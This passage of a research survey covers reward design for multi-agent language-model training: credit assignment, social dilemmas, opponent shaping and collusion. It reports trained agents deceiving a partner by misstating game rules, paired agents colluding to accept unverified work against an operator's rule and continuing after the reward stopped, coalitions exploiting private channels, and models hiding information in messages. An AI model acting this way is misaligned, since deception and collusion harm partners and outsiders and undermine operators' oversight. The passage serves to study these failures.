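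Exact values would not solve every problem. If the refiner ignores all critiques, a perfect critique has the same value as an empty one, so the verifier has nothing to learn from. The refiner, in turn, has no reason to start reading poor critiques. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem in team training.

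Players can also free-ride because effort reduces their own reward. Suppose a player's effort takes 1 from its own reward and adds 2 to a score that four players split equally. The player gets back only 0.5, so it does better by doing nothing. A joint reward that included everyone's losses from effort would rise by 1 and favour the effort.

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) study teams in which the resources a player uses, such as tokens, count against that player alone. They give each player an equal share of the result, plus a bonus proportional to its own score multiplied by the team's. They train with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, and prove that under their assumptions contributing becomes the only equilibrium.

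### Comparing the team with and without one player

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO) measures a player's contribution by removing that player. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply it to a thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a solver, which reads this and answers a mathematics question. The solver also answers the question without the thinker's text. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the thinker's credit is

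$$\Delta=R_{\text{team}}-R_{\text{solver alone}}$$

The thinker gets 1 if the team succeeds but the solver alone fails, −1 if the solver alone succeeds but the team fails, and 0 if both do equally well. The solver can't be scored by removing it, because the team would then have no answer, so it trains on a mixture of the team's result and its own solo result. The solo result counts for more when the thinker has helped little.

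In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained teams with GRPO, using either CCPO or a reward shared by both players. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of the tests:

| Base model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
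| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO led with every model on MATH500, but by only 1 to 2.2 points in single training runs, and a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies a test of 40 questions. When trained with GSPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 team scored 87.0% on MATH500 with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO. Li and colleagues conclude that neither reward is better in every case.

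The subtraction may not help the thinker under GRPO, which already subtracts the average reward for the same question. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce noise, but their comparison is with subtracting nothing.

Suppose the team tries a question four times and succeeds in the first two attempts, while the solver alone succeeds in the first and third. Subtracting each solo result from the team's result gives the thinker credits of 0, 1, −1 and 0. Its first message led to a correct answer and its fourth to a wrong one, yet both get the same credit. The solver wrote its solo answers without seeing either message, so the difference between its first and fourth solo results comes from luck. Subtracting the average of the four solo results instead would remove this luck, but GRPO would then cancel that average and leave the same update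 as the shared reward.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed the thinker after CCPO training, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that the solver used the thinker's text. They report no such test for teams trained with the shared reward, so it is unknown whether CCPO reduced free-riding.

### Separate rewards for searching and answering

Another way to divide credit is to define success for each role. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, do this in Divide and Cooperate, a reinforcement-learning method for teams that answer factual questions. A searcher collects documents, and a generator answers from them or declines because they are insufficient. The rewards are:

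| Documents | Generator's response | Searcher | Generator | Both, if paid for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The searcher gets a reward even if the generator misreads good documents, but not if the generator declines to use them. This encourages the searcher to find documents that the current generator can use. The generator gets a reward for recognising bad documents. In the experiments, software counts documents as sufficient if they contain the known correct answer, even if the match is accidental.

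With Qwen3-8B, this team averaged 47.2% on seven question-answering tests. When Park and colleagues instead rewarded the searcher for a correct final answer, the average fell to 45.6%, the same as Search-R1, a single model trained to do both jobs. Dividing the work therefore raised the average above Search-R1's only when the searcher had its own reward.

Rewarding the searcher only for finding sufficient documents gave an average score of 45.0%. The searcher improved quickly, but the generator did not learn to use the documents it was given. Much of the lower average comes from Bamboogle, a small test on which the score fell by 8.8 points. On the other six tests, this reward did slightly better than a reward for correct answers.

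The separate rewards also led the generator to decline too often, because declining is easier to learn than answering from difficult documents. To counter this, Park and colleagues mixed irrelevant documents with sufficient ones during training, so that the generator practised finding the answer among them. Without the added documents, the average fell to 44.6%, a larger drop than either change to the searcher's reward caused.

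DPO would need only part of this design, because both of the generator's responses in a pair start from the same documents. But if only correct answers earned a reward, responses to insufficient documents would usually all score 0, so they couldn't form a preference pair. With a reward for declining, a response that declines could be labeled as preferred over one that answers incorrectly.

### The case for a joint reward

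The trouble with over-declining supports an argument by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that individual rewards need careful design for every role and can pull players in different directions, while a joint reward lets players work out how to divide a task. Their method extends GRPO to teams by training every player on the same joint result.

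In one experiment, two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models write a program without communicating. One writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The joint reward measures whether the two functions work together, because the helper can't be fully judged by itself. For example, a helper that returns a number as text may work with one main function and break another.

Liu and colleagues measured how many tests the programs passed on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set chosen because its problems divide well:

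| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, writing in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Untrained pair, main function written second | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned single model, 7 billion parameters | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Pair trained on a joint reward, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Pair trained on a joint reward, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

The pairs divided the work in several ways. Sometimes the helper contained the core logic and the main function added a fallback. Other times, the main function split the problem and passed part of it to the helper.

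The joint reward gives points in stages for the right structure, valid syntax and passed tests, plus a bonus when the main function makes proper use of the helper. Without that bonus, the main player could ignore its partner and still pass the tests. In a second experiment, two players wrote a short and a long summary of the same post. Their reward measured length, shared vocabulary and linking words but not accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence of good teamwork.

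The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that this kind of shared-reward GRPO does not directly address free-riding. Liu and colleagues compare their pairs with single models and untrained pairs, but not with pairs trained on individual rewards. Their results therefore show that a shared reward can teach cooperation, but not that it works better than individual rewards.

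*COSAC* (2026) offers a closer comparison, in which four small Qwen3 models answer science questions in turn, each reading the answers before its own. Both *COSAC* and multi-agent GRPO use the team's reward, but *COSAC* estimates how much each player's choice of answer contributed to it. When the team needed to agree on the correct answer, *COSAC* reached an average final reward of 0.91, versus 0.84 for multi-agent GRPO. When the reward depended on individual correctness, multi-agent GRPO scored slightly higher, within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions, but it suggests that estimating each player's contribution helps most when one player's mistake can ruin the whole team's result.

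## Social dilemmas: individual reward, summed reward and exploitation

Everyone on a problem-solving team gains if the final answer is correct. In a social dilemma, each player earns more by acting selfishly, at least in the short run, but if everyone does so, they are all worse off than if they had cooperated.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the repeated version, they play many rounds and see what the other did in each. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used these payoffs for each round:

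| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| Player defects | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

A fixed partner makes the same move every round, whatever the player does. Against such a partner, individual reward favours defection, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects.

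If the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. It raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. Summed reward therefore favours cooperation more strongly against a defector, even though the defector gets all 5 points.

### Why a fixed weight cannot teach reciprocity

Individual and summed reward are two points on a scale. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, write a player's reward as

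$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

where $X$ is the player's own score, $Y$ is the partner's, and $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1. Individual reward has $\lambda=0$ and summed reward has $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=-1$, one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma adds $\lambda$ times the other player's reward to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3+3\lambda$ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better if $\lambda$ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5\lambda$ and defecting is worth $1+\lambda$, so cooperation is better if $\lambda$ is above 1/4. No single weight makes a player cooperate only with cooperators, because $\lambda$ would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4. With a weight of 0.5, the player does the opposite of reciprocating, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

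The calculation changes if the partner reacts, as in tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating against it lowers the player's reward by 1 or 2 points in the current round but makes the partner cooperate in the next, which adds 3 points if the player cooperates in that round and 4 if the player defects. Individual reward therefore favours cooperation in every round but the last, as long as the rollouts continue far enough to include the partner's response.

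### The three games

Piche and colleagues trained language models on three repeated games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma above, with the moves labelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their claims add up to more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their claims.

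The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, the players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. A player holding paper doesn't know whether the other has rock or scissors, so it has to ask or guess. Each player sends one message, then both claim a share of the coins. The game reveals both hands and claims before the next round, which exposes any lie.

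The best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. Each player has the winning hand in half the rounds on average, so the rules imply these average payoffs per round:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest cooperators | 50 | 50 |
| Two players who always claim all ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| A cooperator and a player who always claims all ten | 25 | 52.5 |

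These payoffs have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, but the incentive to defect is small. A player who always claims everything gains only 2.5 points a round, whatever the partner does, and lowers the partner's score by 25.

### Individual reward: greedy play in every model tested

Piche and colleagues first trained each model with GRPO on individual reward. The model played both sides with the same adapter weights, and each side's update used that side's own payoff. They tested several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them ended up playing greedily in all three games.

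In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than mutual defection yields, then gradually fell to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play yields before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. A likely reason is that the untrained models did not punish defection consistently enough to make it unprofitable.

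In Split No-Comm, the trained players made the highest possible claim for every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. If both players claim everything regardless of the messages, lying earns no extra reward, so training would not favour it.

The same reward taught a model to deceive a partner that believed its claims. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. GPT-5 nano accepted these claims and gave up coins. This was a single training run, but the later version of the paper includes an example in which the same tactic works on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning in that example dealt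 with arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying.

### What the paper shows about summed reward

Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs only in Trust-and-Split, again with GRPO. In the other two games, they used hand-written programs as the unconditional cooperators, so those results don't show what agents learn from summed reward.

When playing with each other, the summed-reward agents earned 49.9 points a round, almost the maximum of 50. Against greedy agents trained on individual reward, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The summed-reward agents would have earned more, 27.5, by claiming everything themselves.

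However, they did well on the measure they were trained on, the sum of the two players' scores. It was 68.1, compared with 55 for two greedy players. More training on the same reward would not teach them to resist exploitation, because resisting would lower that sum.

Their score of 17.5 is also below the 25 that the rules imply for a consistent cooperator, so they may sometimes have given up coins that were worth more to them. Summed reward doesn't favour that mistake, because the total is only 10 if a player with the winning hand believes a lie and claims nothing, but 55 if that player claims all ten coins. But agents that train only with honest copies of themselves get no practice in spotting lies.

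The greedy agents in this test had been trained against other greedy agents. Piche and colleagues did not train an agent specifically to exploit the summed-reward agents, so the paper does not show how much such an agent could gain. If the summed-reward agents always treated a lying agent's claims as true, that agent would earn 55 points a round and they would earn none.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

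*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Advantage Alignment, a reinforcement-learning method developed for small neural networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which a player considers how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models.

In their version of GRPO, the weight on everything player 1 wrote in round $t$ is its advantage, $A_t^1$. This is how much more the player earned from that round onwards than it did on average in parallel games with the same random events. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

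$$C_t=A_t^1+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1\Big)A_t^2$$

- $A_t^1$ is the player's own advantage, as in GRPO.
- The sum in brackets adds up the player's advantages from earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if the game has gone well for the player so far.
- $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the round turned out well for the partner.
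- $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) With $\beta=0$ the method is ordinary GRPO.

When the game has gone well for the player, the added term raises the probability of moves that help the partner and lowers the probability of moves that hurt the partner. When it has gone badly, the term does the opposite.

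Take $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the player and −3 for the partner. These advantages are invented. If the player's only earlier advantage was +2, in the previous round, the weight on defecting is

$$1+0.45\times(0.9\times2)\times(-3)=-1.43$$

and training makes defection less likely, although it pays. If the earlier advantage was −2, the weight is +3.43 and training makes defection more likely.

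Unlike a fixed weight, this gives the player a $\lambda$ that depends on how the game has gone. Two moves from the same information state share a past, so the sum in brackets is equal for both. With exact advantages, the formula therefore ranks the moves by the player's own value plus $\lambda$ times the partner's, where $\lambda$ is 0.81 after the good round and −0.81 after the bad one.

Duque and colleagues derive the added term from the assumption that the partner tries to maximise its own return, and that the probability of each of its moves grows exponentially with the move's value to it. If the partner makes a move that helps the player, the player can make such moves more common by ensuring that the partner does well afterwards, which raises the value of the helpful move to the partner.

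The trainer therefore needs access to the partner's payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, the players still do not need to see each other's hands, because only the update uses the partner's advantage.

### What the Advantage Alignment agents learned

Piche and colleagues ran the method eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, as Duque and colleagues' small networks had done. They cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost only the first round. Over ten rounds against that program, tit-for-tat earns 9 points and always defecting earns 10.

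In Split No-Comm, the agents earned about 86% of the reward from full cooperation. Against defectors, they earned only a little less than greedy play would. The first version of the paper describes their strategy as similar to grim trigger, where one defection can end cooperation permanently. In an example from the later version, the agent is more forgiving, responding to a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again.

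In Trust-and-Split, the agents cooperated with each other and with the summed-reward agents, but almost always defected against greedy agents. In one game, the partner claimed all ten coins in round 6, although they were worth less to it than to the agent. The agent did the same in round 7. The partner gave up the coins in round 8, and the agent gave them up in return in round 9.

Not every run succeeded. Two of the eight runs on Trust-and-Split ended in constant greedy play, as did two on Split No-Comm, and one run on the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which made the agents' language drift. Mutual defection may also be hard to leave. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at any equilibrium, and constant defection by both players is an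 equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

To keep the agents from getting stuck this way, Piche and colleagues had them play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. This variety alone did not produce cooperation in three runs with $\beta=0$, so the added term was necessary. Too large a $\beta$ caused another problem, because agents could raise the added term by making their own advantages negative (the product of two negative numbers is positive).

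### Agents trained to exploit a reciprocator

A new opponent could still learn to exploit a strategy that holds up against existing greedy agents. To test this, Piche and colleagues froze Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them in Trust-and-Split, using GRPO on individual reward. The new agents learned to cooperate and could not earn more by exploiting their partners, whereas the same kind of training had taught an agent to exploit GPT-5 nano.

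The test used only the six agents that had learned to cooperate. Leaving out the other two probably does not overstate the method's robustness, because an agent that always claims everything is hard to exploit. But the result applies only to successful runs, and a trainer would have to identify them.

The experiment also shows that individual reward does not always produce greedy players. With the same game and reward, GRPO training produced greedy players in self-play and cooperative ones against a partner that retaliated.

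*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can influence their opponents' learning to exploit them in competitive games, and to guide them towards mutual benefit in cooperative ones. The ability to influence a partner's learning therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. Advantage Alignment leads to reciprocity because of how it combines the two players' advantages.

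### One negotiation with three objectives

Liao and colleagues changed only the objective of one game, Deal or No Deal, in which players divide items. *IB-RL* also used this game. In Liao and colleagues' version, each player knows only its own item values. After talking, each player privately submits a proposal, and both score zero unless the proposals match.

GPT-3.5 was trained with filtered behaviour cloning, a method similar to STaR as used in GameTalk. In each of up to ten iterations, the model played 500 games against itself and was then fine-tuned on the dialogues with above-average rewards. Each game supplied two dialogues, one from each player's side. Under summed reward, both dialogues had the same score, so the filter kept both or discarded both, regardless of which player had made the deal possible.

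The table shows average scores before training and the best scores reported after it. People played against the models and were paid according to the points they earned.

| Objective | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score ($\lambda=0$) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Sum of both scores ($\lambda=1$) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

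The second row gives the two players' combined points, so 12.1 is about 6 points each, barely more than the 5.8 that players earned in self-play when each was trained on its own score. The highest possible average is 7.5 points each under either objective. Training on individual reward therefore lowered players' scores only slightly here, although it led to much lower payoffs in Piche and colleagues' games.

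The rules explain much of the difference. A greedy claim in Trust-and-Split always earns some coins, while in Deal or No Deal it leaves both players with nothing unless the other player concedes. A player trained on its own score in Deal or No Deal therefore has to propose something its partner will accept.

Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or contradicted what it had said. After ten iterations, it reached a valid deal in 96.4% of games under individual reward and 91.0% under summed reward. Liao and colleagues found little sign that it had learned better negotiating tactics. When they excluded failed negotiations, scores in games with people under individual reward did not rise with further training.

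Summed reward did lead to more efficient deals in self-play. In 89.6% of games, neither player could have gained without the other losing, compared with 46.0% under individual reward. With people, the order was reversed:

| After ten iterations, with people | Own score | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal | 76.5% | 64.0% |
| Reached an efficient deal | 49.0% | 38.0% |

Dialogues became longer under summed reward, where players gain by sharing all their information, and shorter under individual reward. People sometimes did not finish reading the long messages and then submitted proposals that did not match. The summed-reward models' scores with people also peaked before the tenth iteration and then declined, so sharing a goal with a partner does not ensure that a model learns to communicate well with new partners.

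Neither objective made the models less honest. GPT-4 checked the dialogues for false statements about values, impossible proposals and broken agreements. The share of messages with such problems fell from 27% to 6% under individual reward and from 24% to 4% under summed reward. In GameTalk's price competition, by contrast, a bonus for influencing the opponent encouraged misleading talk. GPT-3.5 also started with so many errors that it could easily get more deals by learning to state its values correctly.

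### Strict competition and the inverted proposals

With $\lambda=-1$, every deal gives one player a positive reward and the other an equally large negative one, unless they split the points evenly. The player facing a negative reward does better by refusing. Deals were rare to begin with, so few games had a positive score for the model to learn from. Liao and colleagues therefore also kept games that ended in a deal with a score of zero.

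The models then reached agreement with copies of themselves more often, but only through an odd convention in which each player proposed the items that the other player should receive. Two players who both do this submit matching proposals, but their proposals don't match those of a partner who follows the instructions. The models did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests with people about 95% of games ended without a deal.

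This problem does not show up in average scores, because under strict competition the two scores in self-play always add up to zero. The training method also contributed to the failure, since a few lucky games made up much of the training data.

### What should also hold for DPO

None of these experiments used DPO, but some of their conclusions follow from the reward alone and should hold for preference pairs too.

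In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, the payoff table alone determines which move a preference pair marks as better. How far DPO then moves the player can be worked out as it was for the seller's game. Suppose the player starts out cooperating half the time, each pair compares the two moves in a single round, and the soft labels use exact values with $\gamma=1$ and DPO's $\beta=0.5$. Full training would lead to these rates of cooperation:

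| Reward | With a partner who always cooperates | With a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2% | 12% |
| Sum of both players | 88% | 99.8% |

The summed-reward player would cooperate more with the defector than with the cooperator. Hard labels would push all four rates towards 0% or 100% but would not change which move wins. Unconditional cooperation with greedy partners therefore results from the summed score, and switching from GRPO to DPO would not prevent it.

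How greedy an agent becomes under individual reward also depends on its partner. Preference pairs from rollouts with a fixed partner favour defection, while pairs from rollouts with tit-for-tat favour cooperation. A trainer who wants cooperative players without changing the reward could use reciprocating partners in the rollouts.

Advantage Alignment could in principle supply labels for DPO too, though Piche and colleagues did not try this. For each pair of messages, the trainer would estimate both players' payoffs from the same rollouts and rank the messages by the player's own estimated payoff plus $\lambda$ times the partner's, with $\lambda$ set by the earlier rounds. Piche and colleagues' parallel games would not supply these pairs, because their histories differ after the first round and DPO would need games forked at the same information state. GRPO can use such parallel games, since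 comparing a result with an average from other games adds noise but no bias.

Other findings, such as the number of failed runs, the size of the gains and the inverted proposals, depend on how the models were trained and could change with a different method. The models' behaviour at the start also depends on their training. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested released models from seven families at three stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training with DPO or reinforcement learning. This training did not use game payoffs. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

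Showing the models the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. A model that has been through ordinary preference training may therefore be less forgiving in long games even before any training on payoffs. Most of the change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so DPO is unlikely to be the main cause.

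## Collusion: when the jointly rewarded players are only some of those affected

In the social dilemmas, the summed reward covered everyone in the game. But a joint reward can leave out people whom the players' messages affect, such as customers, other players or the person who set the task. Training then favours messages that help the rewarded players, however much those messages harm anyone else.

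In the face-cream market from GameTalk's price competition, if two sellers compete until the price falls to their cost of 70 dollars, they earn nothing, and customers get jars worth 132,250 dollars more to them than they pay. If the sellers agree on 185 dollars, they earn 66,125 dollars together, but the customers' gain falls to about 33,060. The agreement costs customers one and a half times what the sellers make from it. If the reward is the sum of both sellers' payoffs, a message proposing 185 dollars scores higher than one proposing 70, and DPO would train the sellers to send it. Adding the customers' gain to the score reverses the preference. The inspector's false reports and the werewolves' lies also came from scores that left out some of the players affected.

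Experiments on collusion differ in where the incentive to collude comes from. Some train models on a joint reward. Others only describe a joint reward in the prompt, which shows how existing models respond to it but not what they would learn from being trained on it. In a third group, the models collude even though each pursues its own reward.

### Training on a joint reward

Some trainers reward whole teams jointly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team on one collective result, without estimating what each contributed. It also reports that the reward used to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combined the team's result with a collaboration bonus and a penalty for slowness. Such rewards cover the team but may leave out the people its work affects.

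There is little direct evidence of collusion from this kind of training. The salesperson and customer in *IB-RL*, trained with GRPO on a shared reward, learned to reach easy agreements. LSPO's werewolves learned to deceive through DPO, but the rules of Werewolf require them to work against the village. Misspecified rewards in training have also led models to hide information in their messages. A cleaner test would train the same players twice with DPO, once on the sum of their own payoffs and once on a sum that also includes outsiders' payoffs, and compare the harm to outsiders.

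### Two agents that check each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work under a rule they cannot follow. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same game to test whether collusion continues after the incentive for it is gone. Cahyono's agents received no training on the game and knew the reward only from the prompt and from feedback after each episode.

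In each episode, two agents, Alice and Bob, test different Python functions and record whether each one contains a bug. They exchange messages of up to 200 characters, then accept or reject each other's work. The rule requires them to base each verdict on the partner's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. Neither agent can ever send its complete log, so only a rejection follows the rule.

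Alice and Bob judge each other's work. Each earns 10 points if its own verdict is accurate and another 10 if its partner's is, so they always earn the same total. The reward is therefore joint, although the prompt presents it as each agent's own. Accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept, which earns them points while violating the operator's rule.

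Cahyono, Shi, Zhang and Yang found at least one collusive episode in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

Cahyono tested three models, each playing both roles. Without a reward, no pair colluded in 150 episodes per model. In the runs with a reward, Cahyono saved each conversation at its second collusive episode. Reaching that point took an average of 6 episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's model colluded soonest and had received a collaboration bonus in training, but the three models differ in too many ways to establish a link between the two.

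Cahyono then continued each of 15 saved conversations per model several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
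| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents' memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion mostly continued after the reward stopped. These rates may overstate its persistence, because Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded twice within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions from a database instead of testing code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

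The unexplained penalty had little effect, but it was also weak. If Bob's work is correct, Alice gains 10 points for accepting it and loses 10 to the penalty, so she is no worse off than if she rejected it. Bob still gains 10 points when she accepts.

### Replacing a partner, wiping memory and repairing the channel

Cahyono replaced one agent in a colluding pair by wiping its memory. This ended the pair's collusion but did not change the behaviour of the agent that stayed. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted unverified work, while the remaining agent kept accepting it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

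While the reward stayed in place, the newcomer also learned to accept. Within five episodes, the pair had colluded at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, this happened in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

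After the reward stopped, wiping both memories always ended collusion, but removing part of the memory often did not. Removing the record of past messages reduced collusion to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. In a pilot with five conversations, GPT-6-Luna agents stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory, even though it still held later episodes in which they had colluded without a reward.

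A memory wipe works here because the agents learned to collude within the conversation. If DPO had trained them to accept unverified work, the habit would be in the model's weights, and wiping their memory would not remove it.

Cahyono also removed the cause of the problem by telling the agents that complete logs now fit through the channel. To test whether the agents would use the logs, Cahyono planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes per conversation. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 with DeepSeek and 2 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

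Cahyono concludes that the repair ended collusion immediately. But the measure differs from the one in the table, because accepting good work no longer breaks the rule once complete logs are available. The result shows that the agents used proper evidence when they had it and had not learned to accept everything.

Other tests of GPT-6-Luna support this reading. Even without the repair, colluding agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases when their partner admitted that it might be wrong. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, none of the 60 answers was a lie, although a truthful answer lost the partner 10 points. Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable response to an impossible rule, and thinks the problem is agents that keep accepting work after the reward is gone or when they have a new partner.

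### Colosseum: measuring what a coalition costs the team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm collusion causes as regret, which is how far the team falls short of the best cooperative result. Counting broken rules is easy but does not show the size of that harm. The agents share out software tickets, schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. In the ticket task, each agent claims one ticket, and the team's score rises with the number and priority of tickets claimed and falls with their costs and with duplicate claims.

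Let $F$ be the team's score, $x^*$ the best cooperative set of choices, $\tilde x_S$ the choices of a coalition $S$, and $\bar x_{-S}$ the choices of everyone else. The coalition counts as collusive if

$$F(x^*)-F(\tilde x_S,\bar x_{-S})\ge\Delta$$

for a chosen threshold $\Delta$ above zero. In practice, the team's result under normal operation can stand in for the best one.

A team can also underperform through incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues compare members of the coalition with outsiders. They calculate each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average shortfall minus the members' average. If outsiders missed out on 4 points each and members on 1, the advantage is 3. A language model separately rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

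In some teams, two agents had a private channel, and the results were compared with those of teams without one. In one version, the two agents had only the team's instructions. In the other, they were prompted to maximise the coalition's joint reward. Neither version involved training.

| Change after adding the private channel | Not told of a coalition reward | Told of a coalition reward |
|---|---|---|
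| Models with higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Without a coalition reward, 11 of 19 is close to chance. The average advantage across all the models rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The message scores rose more reliably, by 0.51. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often choose actions that do not carry out the plan. For instance, colluding Kimi-K2 agents gained little even when they chose first and better options were available.

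Some of the plans may have been ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent with no coalition reward tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which would help the whole team. The private channel also gives the two agents more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy. GPT-4.1-mini did act on its advantage. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 in 50 paired runs, though Nakamura and colleagues chose it for this test because it had stood out earlier.

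Telling agents that they shared a reward had a clearer effect than giving them a place to conspire. In a ticket task with Kimi-K2, simply instructing agents to maximise the coalition's reward produced a larger advantage than prompts urging them to deceive others.

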